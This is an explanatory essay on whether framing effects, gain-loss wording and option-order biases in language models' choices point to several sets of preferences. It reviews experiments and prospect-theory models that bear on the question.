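# Framing effects and preference reversals in language models as evidence of composite agency

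## What does it mean to say that a language model has several selves?

People increasingly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose which applicant to interview, which treatment to recommend or which of two risky plans to adopt. A model's choice often changes when someone rewords the question, swaps the order of the options or sets the question inside a larger task, even though the options stay the same. Psychologists have documented similar shifts in people since the 1970s, and some researchers describe a person who shifts in this way as more than one chooser sharing a body. A language model might likewise be a composite agent, meaning an agent whose choices result from combining several sets of preferences by some rule. Changing the wording would then change which set has the most influence.

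Framing effects and preference reversals also have more ordinary explanations than several selves. The model's answers may be noisy, or it may have one set of preferences that contradicts itself. Telling these explanations apart requires being careful about what a model does when it "chooses".

### How a model produces a choice

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the prompt asks for a single letter, A or B, one draw decides the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so these models make many draws first, any of which can affect the answer.

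A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Leaving aside every token except A and B, and writing *z* for a token's score and *T* for the temperature, the probability of answering A is

P(A) = exp(*z*_A / *T*) / [exp(*z*_A / *T*) + exp(*z*_B / *T*)]

Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's. The model then answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the figure approaches 100%, and "temperature 0" by convention means that the program always picks the highest-scoring token. Temperature changes how often the model answers B, but A remains the more likely answer.

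A model's answers can vary between repeats of one prompt, because they are sampled randomly, and between prompts, because different text produces different scores for the possible answers. If a model answers A in 73 of 100 runs with one wording and in 40 of 100 with another, its answers show both kinds of variation, but only the difference between 73 and 40 bears on whether the wording matters.

Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all of the variation between repeats (small numerical differences on the servers can still change the answer when two options are nearly tied), but it exaggerates the variation between prompts. If a new wording moves A's lead from 0.1 to minus 0.1, the share of A answers falls from about 52% to about 48% at temperature 1, but from 100% to 0% at temperature 0. One answer per prompt is therefore weak evidence.

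Experimenters handle this in different ways. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, kept the temperature at 1.0 and ran each version of each question 30 times, each in a new conversation so that no run could influence the next. They also randomized whether the safe option appeared as A or B. This keeps a preference for one letter from being mistaken for a preference for safety, but it means that the 30 runs are not strict repeats of a single prompt. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set the temperature to 0 and gave the model each pair of options ten times in one order and ten times in the other. With random sampling turned off, a model that picks an option in 10 of those 20 trials is probably not choosing at random, and may be picking whichever option comes first every time.

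### Preferences, orderings and frames

Suppose a model might have to choose between funding three projects: protecting 10 hectares of forest (A), restoring a village library (B), and protecting 20 hectares of the same forest (A+). The model prefers one option to another, under a given prompt, if it picks that option in more than half of many repeated runs. Suppose it prefers A+ to A, and A to B. Transitivity requires that it also prefer A+ to B. If it does, its preferences form an ordering, which is a complete ranking with no cycles, with A+ first, A second and B third.

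A utility function assigns a number to each option, with a higher number for the preferred option in any pair. Here 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 90, 2 and 1, since only the order of the numbers matters for choices among certain outcomes. Now suppose that the model, asked about the remaining pair, picks the library over the 20 hectares. No utility function can represent this cycle, because A+ would need a higher number than A, A a higher number than B, and B a higher number than A+. Ajayi and colleagues test for this kind of cycle.

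In the standard theory, the value of a gamble is its expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For gambles, the size of the gaps between utilities therefore matters as well as their order.

The best-known challenge to that theory is Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose one of two programs against it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under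 the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first program.

Four hundred dead out of 600 is the same outcome as 200 saved. Whatever utilities a person gives to 600, 200 and 0 survivors, the choice is between *u*(200) and ⅓*u*(600) + ⅔*u*(0), and neither value depends on the wording. An expected-utility maximizer who cares about who lives and who dies can favor either program, but has to favor the same one both times. The experiment does not show any individual breaking this rule, since different people answered the two versions, but a gap of 50 points between groups of that size is far too large to explain by chance differences between the groups. With a language model, an experimenter can put both versions to the same model in separate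 conversations, with no risk that it remembers the other version and tries to be consistent.

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and probabilities. A model's answer doesn't reveal its conception of a choice, so it is safer to define a frame as any feature of how a choice is presented that leaves the options unchanged. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. A preference reversal is stronger, because the chooser must prefer A to B under one way of asking and B to A under another. It is also broader, because the two ways of asking need not differ in how they describe the options. *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) recounts a classic case in which people choose the lottery with the better chance of winning over the one with the bigger prize,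 then put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. A model that moves from 95% safe choices to 60% when the options are reworded shows a framing effect without a reversal.

### The divided chooser

The economist Thomas Schelling came to the idea of several selves by thinking about people who fight their own later choices. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he recalls going to bed as a boy with one blanket too few, to toughen himself like the polar explorer Admiral Byrd. The boy who decided this was warm. A cold boy woke in the night, cursed him, and resolved to put the blanket back the next day, but at bedtime the warm boy was in charge again. Schelling also treats smokers and dieters as pairs of selves competing for control, each able to plan against the other.

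In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) claims only that people behave "as if" two selves took turns in command, and he declines to say whether two selves really exist. He also excludes ordinary changes of mood. Someone who wants different food at breakfast and at dinner, or who is a warrior by day and a romantic by night, is not in conflict with himself, because each mood can accommodate the other. A smoker who flushes his cigarettes away is in conflict with himself, because he is trying to stop the person he will be in three hours from smoking.

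The same reserve makes sense for models, where "preference" and "self" name patterns in behavior and imply nothing about experience. A self is an internally consistent set of preferences that governs choice in some contexts or on some occasions. This notion is weaker than Schelling's because the selves need not plot against each other, but it keeps the spirit of his exclusion. A model that picks formal words for a contract and slang for a song has not changed its preferences, because the circumstances give it reason to choose differently. The interesting cases are those where the model's choice changes although nothing relevant to the options has.

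Psychologists later tried to call up different selves on purpose. In experiments that Shafir describes, he and Robyn LeBoeuf gave undergraduates one of two short surveys. One asked about matters such as co-ed bathrooms in the dorms, to bring their social lives to mind, and the other asked about politics, to bring out the scholar. Everyone then chose between serious and frivolous goods, such as *The Economist* or *Cosmopolitan*. Students whose survey had evoked the scholar picked the serious item more often. Another experiment used people born in East Asia who had lived in the United States for nearly 16 years on average. Half answered questions about their Chinese background and half about their American lives, and those reminded of their American lives gave more stereotypically American answers on conformity and cooperation. (The first half read everything in Chinese and the second half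 in English, so the language may have done some of the work.)

These effects occur only under some conditions, which makes them more informative. In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010) found them only in people who held the identity in question and identified with it, a pattern that random error alone would not easily explain. They also found that people were less satisfied with a choice when a different identity was salient afterwards, which comes closer to Schelling's quarrel. The effects also depend on which identity is made salient. In *Social Identity and Preferences*, Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2010) report that making ethnic identity salient led Asian-American subjects to make more patient choices, while making gender salient changed neither patience nor attitudes to risk.

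None of this establishes that people contain separate, complete preference orderings. A reminder might only change how much weight a single decision-maker gives to a value such as being studious, and the choices would look the same. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2007) discusses an experiment in which people first considered whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Elster concludes that there was no real preference to elicit. If so, such answers don't express the preferences of even one self, so they can't show how many selves there are.

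### Three explanations of one shift

Suppose a hypothetical model answers the disease problem 100 times in each wording. It chooses the sure option in 80 runs when the outcomes are given as lives saved, and in 30 runs when they are given as deaths. This pattern is close to what real models do.

Noise, meaning random error in choices without a change of preference, could explain this gap, but not through random sampling alone. If the true rate were the same under both wordings, a gap of 50 points would practically never occur in samples of this size. Noise can also enter through the prompt. Any rewording might shift the scores for reasons unrelated to gains and losses, and an experimenter with only one gain version and one loss version would then see a large, repeatable gap. Testing more wordings would help, because these shifts should go in both directions and mostly cancel out, whereas repeating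 the same two prompts would leave them in place. This is why Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their questions, and why they caution that their error margins mainly reflect variation between runs of the same prompts and capture little of the uncertainty about new scenarios.

The shift could instead come from a single inconsistent utility function, one that gives the same outcome different values under different descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman explain the human result roughly this way in prospect theory. People value gains and losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters less than the one before. For example, suppose the value of a gain is its square root, the value of a loss is minus its square root, and probabilities are taken at face value, though the full theory adjusts them too. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of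 saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the sure option is preferred. Losing 400 for certain is worth minus 20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth minus 16.3, so the gamble is preferred. The same rule produces both choices, and only the reference point changes. If the invented model works like this, it should show the same shift on reservoirs, budgets and wildfires, wherever the wording turns gains into losses.

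To say that a language model has several selves is to say that it has several sets of preferences, each consistent on its own terms, and that different sets produce its answers on different occasions. In the disease problem, talk of lives saved would call up a cautious set, and talk of deaths a risk-seeking one. This fits a common picture of language models, in which training on human writing teaches them many personas, characters with their own traits and preferences, and the prompt determines which one the model enacts. Ajayi and colleagues contrast that picture with the rival claim that models have stable values of their own. The disease problem alone can't distinguish several selves from one inconsistent utility function, because both predict the same answers. Their predictions differ for the other choices the model makes under the same wording, because a cautious self should also bring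 its other preferences, including those unrelated to risk. Selves might also alternate between runs of the same prompt. If an early random draw in a long answer determines which character is speaking, then 100 runs of one question will contain answers from both, and some of the apparent random error will be disagreement between two consistent sets of preferences.

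## How much does gain or loss wording change a model's risky choices?

Researchers gave the disease problem to language models as early as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) reports that GPT-3 gambled more often when the options were worded as deaths instead of lives saved. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found framing effects in GPT-3 on other classic problems. More careful tests of later models have found that the effect is very large in some and hard to detect in others.

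### Six models and four hazards

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models that answered without writing out any reasoning. The models made 11,519 choices about four hazards: an outbreak threatening 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund at risk, a storm heading for 600 units of city equipment, and a wildfire approaching 600 hectares of forest. The safe option always keeps a third of what is at stake, and the risky option keeps all of it or none. The risky option's chance of success is one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire. Every hazard has a gain version and a mirrored loss version, so a difference between the wordings can't come from differences in what is at stake.

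The experimenters also tested whether reading about the options would reduce the effect of the wording. In some runs, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, with titles such as Cost, Timing and Worst case, before choosing. In other runs, it got no cards. The gap in the table is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. Each percentage is based on about 120 runs.

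| Model | Safe choices with no cards, gain / loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

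(The gaps come from unrounded figures, so they can differ by a point from the percentages beside them.)

With no cards, the gaps range from 27 to 79 points. In four of the six models, the majority choice changes from the safe option under gain wording to the gamble under loss wording, so these models show a preference reversal as well as a framing effect. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still choose the safe option more than half the time under loss wording.

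The gap is smaller with two cards than with none in every model, but Chandramouli and Gernand give reasons to doubt that the extra information explains the whole reduction. Most of the cards count against the gamble. They mention delays, unknown side effects and wider damage if it fails, and the models usually opened the cards on reliability and the worst case. A model that would gamble under loss wording therefore reads mostly reasons not to, so its gap can shrink even if it is as sensitive to wording as before. The cards also describe outcomes both as kept and as lost, so the model sees both wordings.

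The prompt format changes too. A model with no cards answers in one turn, while a model with cards first chooses cards and then answers in a second turn. Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem. In that comparison, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

The size of the gap also depends on the exact sentences used. Across the original wording and two paraphrases, the no-card gap varied by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model. The framing effect in these models is well established, but its size in any one model is much less certain. A group of 198 students answered the same scenarios. When they had opened at most one card, they made the safe choice 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. This drop of about 20 points is a poor benchmark for the models, because the students always saw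 the gain scenarios first and saw each hazard in only one wording.

### Models that reason before they answer

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones, their name for models without special training in mathematical reasoning. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles: an 80% chance of 5,000 or 3,500 for certain; a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96; and a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. The models saw the pairs as gains or losses, in either order, with or without a request for an explanation, and with the odds either stated or left to be worked out from a list of past payoffs. Each model answered each version ten times.

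Ge and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of a hypothetical chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of choices rise and fall together across all the versions. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.86 and 1, while their conversational counterparts, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, scored below 0.5. People scored 0.14, but the gambles resemble classic ones on which people are known to depart from expected payoff. The conversational models don't match people's choices well either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human choices, with a correlation of 0.42.

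The conversational models also changed their choices when the options were reordered, when gains became losses and when they were asked for an explanation, while the reasoning models hardly did. The gain and loss versions differ in more than wording, though, because winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it takes the gamble in one version as often as it avoids it in the other, which is what maximizing expected payoff requires. A chooser who dislikes risk in general, and so takes the certain 3,500 both as a gain and as a loss, scores as completely inconsistent on that pair, though disliking risk is not incoherent. Many people play safe with gains and gamble with losses, and that pattern scores as perfectly consistent. This may be why the human participants look less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, a result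 that surprised Ge and colleagues. Their experiment is strong evidence that reasoning models maximize expected payoff on gambles like these, but weaker evidence that rewording doesn't change their choices.

The past-payoff versions test a different kind of frame. The model sees 20 or 100 payoffs drawn from a gamble instead of reading that it pays 100 with probability 0.33. All of the best-known models followed expected payoff less closely when given such a list. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 shifted little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a great deal. Smaller open reasoning models also shifted sharply. Twenty draws can misrepresent the odds, so part of the shift may be a reasonable response to the sample the model saw.

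Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often left them further from it than asking for one sentence did. The prompt asks for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model that writes the letter first chooses before doing any arithmetic.

Ge and colleagues trace the split to training by comparing matched pairs of open-weight models, such as the ordinary and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In this pair and two others, the version trained in mathematical reasoning chose much more like the expected-payoff maximizer. Checkpoints from the later stages of training, which use preference comparisons and rewards, showed no systematic effect. This suggests that the difference comes from the earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. However, the reasoning versions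 also tend to write more before they answer, so these pairs can't fully separate the effect of the training from that of the extra writing.

### Does the split hold in newer models?

On simple lotteries it does, and the newest models are steadier still. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an imaginary currency, against a sure amount between 5 and 15. They then estimated the sure amount at which each model switched. They tried 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 versions with an added sentence that should make no difference. Leaving aside the most extreme fifth of the versions, the switching point did not move at all for GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, and it moved by less than a hundredth of a token for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by about 0.9 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable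 of the four, but its figures measure variation, so the opposite is true.)

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate expected value, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. Older OpenAI models fit this idea, since they came closer to expected value when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their thinking, both of which make the calculation easier. But none of these lotteries involves a loss, and Mikaelson and colleagues themselves expect models to show framing effects.

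Gain or loss wording also affects the advice models give, where the right answer is harder to calculate. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which a user is considering a risky choice, such as putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model answers yes, no or uncertain. Across seven models and four levels of probability, the answer changed with the wording in 32% of cases. The rate was 33% for the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 29% for the conversational GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini was the outlier at 63%.

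Most of these changes are mild, and in 98% of them one of the two answers is "uncertain". The most common change is from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. The answer flips between "yes" and "no" in fewer than 1% of all cases. Noise can't explain the milder changes, because in a follow-up with three of the models, answers disagreed 34% of the time across the two wordings, compared with 7% when the same prompt was repeated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much steadier in that follow-up, with answers that differed between wordings 14% of the time, so its rate depends heavily on which scenarios it gets and how they are phrased.

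The difference between reasoning and conversational models therefore seems to depend on the question. Reasoning models make the same choice under gain and loss wording when the numbers determine the answer, but they can be about as changeable as conversational models when they have to judge whether a 60% chance is good enough.

### One value function measured from a reference point

The square-root rule in the previous section is a special case of prospect theory's value function. For a gain or loss of size *x*, measured from a reference point,

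v(*x*) = *x*^σ for gains

v(−*x*) = −λ*x*^σ for losses

The exponent σ controls how quickly the importance of each additional unit declines, and λ controls how much more heavily losses weigh than gains. Claus explains that in the disease problem, the reference point is nobody saved under one wording and nobody dead under the other.

Ge and colleagues fitted σ = 0.87 to their human participants' choices between gambles with stated odds. With that value, and with λ = 1 so that losses weigh no more than gains, the disease problem works out as follows:

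- Saving 200 for certain is worth 200^0.87 = 100.4, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 600^0.87 / 3 = 87.1. The safe option is better.
- Losing 400 for certain is worth −(400^0.87) = −183.6, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −(2/3 × 600^0.87) = −174.1. The gamble is better.

To turn these values into choice rates, let the probability of choosing the safe option be 1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*)), where *d* is its value minus the gamble's and β measures how reliably the chooser picks the higher-valued option. With β = 0.1, this chooser takes the safe option 79% of the time when the options are worded as lives saved and 28% of the time when they are worded as deaths. These rates nearly match those of the invented model in the previous section, which chose the safe option in 80 and 30 runs out of 100. One value function with a little noise is therefore enough to produce that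 model's framing effect, without a second self.

Any σ below 1 gives both preferences. Loss aversion isn't needed either, because λ multiplies both loss options equally. This matters because models seem to have little loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that versions of prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight of nine models, but with λ between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with a standard human estimate of about 2.25.

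If a model works this way, its choices should shift in the same direction whatever is at stake. Without cards, every model in Chandramouli and Gernand's study did this. The gap between gain and loss wording was at least 23 points both when the outbreak and fund were worded as gains and the storm and wildfire as losses, and when the wordings were swapped. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o no longer fit the pattern. Nearly all of their remaining gap comes from the outbreak worded as deaths, where they chose the safe option 73% and 66% of the time, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. A value function that uses only the numbers wouldn't explain why the gap depends on the topic.

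A stranger exception is Jev, a model built for quick decisions that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave it the original disease problem and an edited version. On the original, the wording barely changed Jev's choices. It took the safe option in every gain-worded run and in 97% of the loss-worded runs. But loss wording raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points on the original and lowered it by 11 on the edited version. A single value function with a fixed σ below 1 should shift that probability in the same direction on both versions.

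Reasoning models' steady choices are stronger evidence against prospect theory on some gambles than on others. Someone with σ = 0.8 who takes probabilities at face value would choose the same options as an expected-payoff maximizer on all three of Ge and colleagues' pairs, both as gains and as losses, but would still reverse on the disease problem. The lottery that Mikaelson and colleagues used doesn't rule this out either. With σ = 0.87, the gamble is worth 9.02 tokens, so someone offered whole numbers of tokens would gamble rather than take 9 but would accept a sure 10. Someone who follows expected value and takes the sure amount in a tie would make the same choices. Perfect scores on these lotteries are therefore compatible with a value function curved enough to produce a framing effect.

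An existing plan can also serve as a reference point. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study that gave 11 models nearly 55,000 prompts about car purchases, recipes, home heating and climate policy. Asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. Loss aversion is a common explanation for this status quo bias in people, but a weak one for models whose λ is near 1. A simpler explanation may be that the two questions differ in substance. A plan already in place has usually passed someone's review, and canceling it takes money and effort, so a sensible adviser might answer differently. The 36-point gap shows that models lean toward existing policies, but it does not isolate the effect of framing.

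### Wording that carries information

The disease problem itself may have the same flaw. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the psychologist David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe program may save more than 200 people in the first version and fewer in the second, so choosing differently makes sense. When Mandel asked people how they understood the numbers, 64% said "at least". The framing effect appeared among them but not among those who took the numbers as exact. If he is right, adding "exactly" should remove the effect, though whether it does so in people is disputed.

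Models learn from text written by people who use numbers this way, so they could easily pick up the same reading. Results from Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrases weakly suggest that this reading doesn't fully explain the framing effect. In one paraphrase "exactly 200 people" will be saved, in another "exactly 400 units" will be lost, and several others use "definitely". With all the versions pooled, the no-card gaps still run from 30 to 88 points. But "exactly" appears in only two of the eight paraphrases, so the pooled result is far from a proper test.

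Wording can also convey something about the speaker. A user who mentions a 40% chance of failure rather than a 60% chance of success may well be worried, and an adviser who notices this has some reason to be more cautious. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors, which break a rule of rationality in an experiment, from mistakes, which lead to bad results in ordinary life. A model that reacts to a user's apparent worry might be making an error without making a mistake.

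This account fits the reasoning models fairly well. In a lottery with stated odds and payoffs, the wording adds nothing useful and has little effect on these models' choices. Zhang and colleagues' advice questions don't state the user's tolerance for risk, and the wording is one of the few clues to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do change their answers with the wording on these questions.

### Famous problems in the training text

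The disease problem appears in textbooks, papers and blogs, usually with its result. A model trained on these texts could produce the human pattern by repeating that result.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the effect of gain and loss wording on gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompts used either the textbook disease problem or an invented one about a logistics failure, and described the task as either a framing experiment or routine work. In the routine-work prompts, the model almost always took the safe option under both wordings, and the gap between the wordings was 2 points on either problem. When the prompt described the task as a framing experiment, the gap was 62 points on the disease problem and 79 points on the invented one.

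If the model were simply recalling the published percentages, it should do so most readily on the published problem. The gap was larger on the invented problem, which is evidence against simple recall. The model may instead have learned that people in framing experiments gamble when outcomes are worded as losses, and acted this out on request. Adding a sentence that described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing reversed the gap, to minus 32 and minus 46 points. The test used only one model and one scenario of each kind, so these numbers could easily change with different scenarios.

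Bose's result casts some doubt on other experiments. Chandramouli and Gernand tell every model that it is "a participant in a decision-making study", which doesn't mention framing but may be enough to make some models act like a typical participant. The gaps they found on storms and wildfires rule out recall of one famous text, but not a learned role. Reasoning models have presumably read the same textbooks, yet their choices stay steady on unlabeled problems. This suggests that knowing about the framing effect isn't enough to produce it, and that the prompt also has to cue it.

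### Failing to see that two descriptions match

A model might also answer differently because it never works out that 400 deaths among 600 people leave 200 survivors. The contrast between reasoning and conversational models supports this explanation more directly than any other. A model that answers with a single letter has little room to restate the problem, while one that writes out its reasoning can calculate the number of survivors from the number of deaths before it chooses.

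Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to help models do this. The first method rewrites the prompt so that it always gives both probabilities, a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 40% chance of a bad one. The rate at which answers changed between the gain and loss versions then fell from 34% to 7%, about the same as the rate of disagreement between repeats of one prompt. This is useful for anyone building an advice tool, but it reveals little about the cause, because the two versions become the same sentence and any remaining difference is noise. The second method keeps the original wording but tells the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice, then to ignore whether the phrasing is positive or negative. The rate fell from 34% to 23%, so about two-thirds of the effect remained. This test is also imperfect, because the required answer format puts the recommendation before the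 explanation, so a conversational model can't write out the conversion first.

A model that sees the equivalence still can't choose between the disease programs by expected survivors, because both save 200 people on average. A model that habitually takes the safe option would give the same answer under both wordings, as gpt-oss-120B did when Bose's prompt didn't name the experiment. All but one of the models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* also tended to take the safe option, choosing the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time when it had the same expected value as the sure amount.

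Mikaelson and colleagues found something similar in more realistic stories. Models were unsteady when a bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue, because the story didn't determine whether to maximize the number or play safe. They were steady when a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, even though they weren't maximizing expected value. Models seem to choose steadily when they have one clear rule to apply, whatever the rule is.

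A prompt can change the rule a model uses to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models obey the axioms of rational choice more often when they think before answering, and that by default they choose the option with the higher expected value. They then prompted a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to take on different emotions while keeping the options and odds the same. When told to be fearful, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to be angry, it accepted gambles that were worse on average than the sure amount. In the paper's example, the model works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then turns it down because the user wants it to show fear.

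## Do preferences reverse when the order of options or the way of asking changes?

Besides rewording a question, an experimenter can change its frame by listing the same two options in the opposite order, or by asking what each is worth instead of which is better. A chooser with a single, stable set of preferences should rank the options the same way every time. Language models often don't, though some of their inconsistencies have little to do with their preferences.

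### A fixed rule that looks like a coin toss

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. Suppose a model always picks the first option it reads. An experimenter asks it to choose between funding a library and funding a park, 100 times with the library first and 100 times with the park first. The model picks the library in 100 of the 200 runs. A model that chose at random would also pick the library about half the time, and an indifferent model might too. Separating the results by order distinguishes position bias from random choice, because the biased model picks the library every time it is listed first and never when it is listed second, while the random model picks it about half the time in either order.

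Averaging over both orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose the library's score is 1 higher on its merits, but whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 3. At temperature 1, the model picks the library 98% of the time when it is listed first and 12% when it is listed second. The average is 55%, but without the bonus it would be 73%. At temperature 0, the same model always picks the first option, so it picks the library exactly 50% of the time across the two orders.

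Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, correct for order effects by averaging scores across both orders instead of averaging choices. If an option leads by 4 in one order and trails by 2 in the other, its average lead is 1. The bonus an option gets from its position cancels out exactly only if it is the same size in both orders.

### How often order decides

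The early evidence came from multiple-choice tests with right answers. As *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) recounts, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changed models' performance by 13% or more, and attributed this to cases where a model was unsure between its top answers. Zheng and colleagues traced the bias to the labels, such as a preference for the letter A. Whether labels cause the bias is still disputed. *GYROval* (2026) cites a preference for "A" in 43 models that persisted when the options were shuffled, but Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used random tokens as labels. Some experiments now control for both order and labels. For example, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses randomly drawn letters and asks every question in both orders.

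Preference questions have no right answer to counter a model's habit of choosing by position. Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They counted how often each of seven open-weight models picked the same position after the portfolios swapped places, and so switched portfolios. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It happened 14% of the time when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios were about equally good according to the model's estimated preferences. In that last group, the rate ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

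Position works mostly as a tie-breaker. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 picked the same position more than 99% of the time, but all three reliably picked the better portfolio when there was one. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the bias has no economic cost because it appears only between identical portfolios. Their 14% figure contradicts this, because it comes from real trade-offs between risk and return.

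Order matters more in some other tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which models, many of them old, chose between pairs of texts such as product descriptions. Order decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. The bias also varied within a single model. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the film summary shown first 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

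*CCD-Bench* (2025), by contrast, had 17 models choose among ten responses to each of 2,182 cultural dilemmas and found that position had a negligible effect by a standard statistical measure. Even so, nine of the ten kinds of response were chosen most often when listed first. When models chose the response representing Confucian Asia, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The analysis also pools all 17 models, so a model that favors early options can cancel out one that favors late ones.

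Totals can also hide changes within a single model. The Korean study varied the position of an "unknown" option in questions about social bias. Using one fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.2 percentage points, but the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer on 7.8% of the questions.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning doesn't reliably reduce order effects. Buchanan and Foster had four small models, none of them a frontier reasoning model, explain themselves before choosing. The estimated bonus for the first option grew in three of them and changed sign in the fourth. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which would raise the chance of picking the first of two equally valued portfolios from 54% to 93%. However, reasoning may make all of a model's final scores more extreme, so a larger bonus doesn't necessarily mean that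 position decides more choices.

### Choices between options a model doesn't rank

Many of these experiments require the model to answer A or B. If a model has no preference between a library and a park and chooses by position, it will pick the library in one order and the park in the other. This is a complete preference reversal by the usual definition, but it occurs because the experimenter didn't let the model say it had no preference.

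Letting a model answer "no preference" would help to show whether its reversals come from being forced to choose. Suppose a model reverses on 40 of 100 pairs when it must pick an option. If it answers "no preference" on most of those 40 when it can, and keeps its choices on the other 60, the forced format produced the reversals. If it still picks an option and its choice still changes with the order, the reversals are harder to dismiss.

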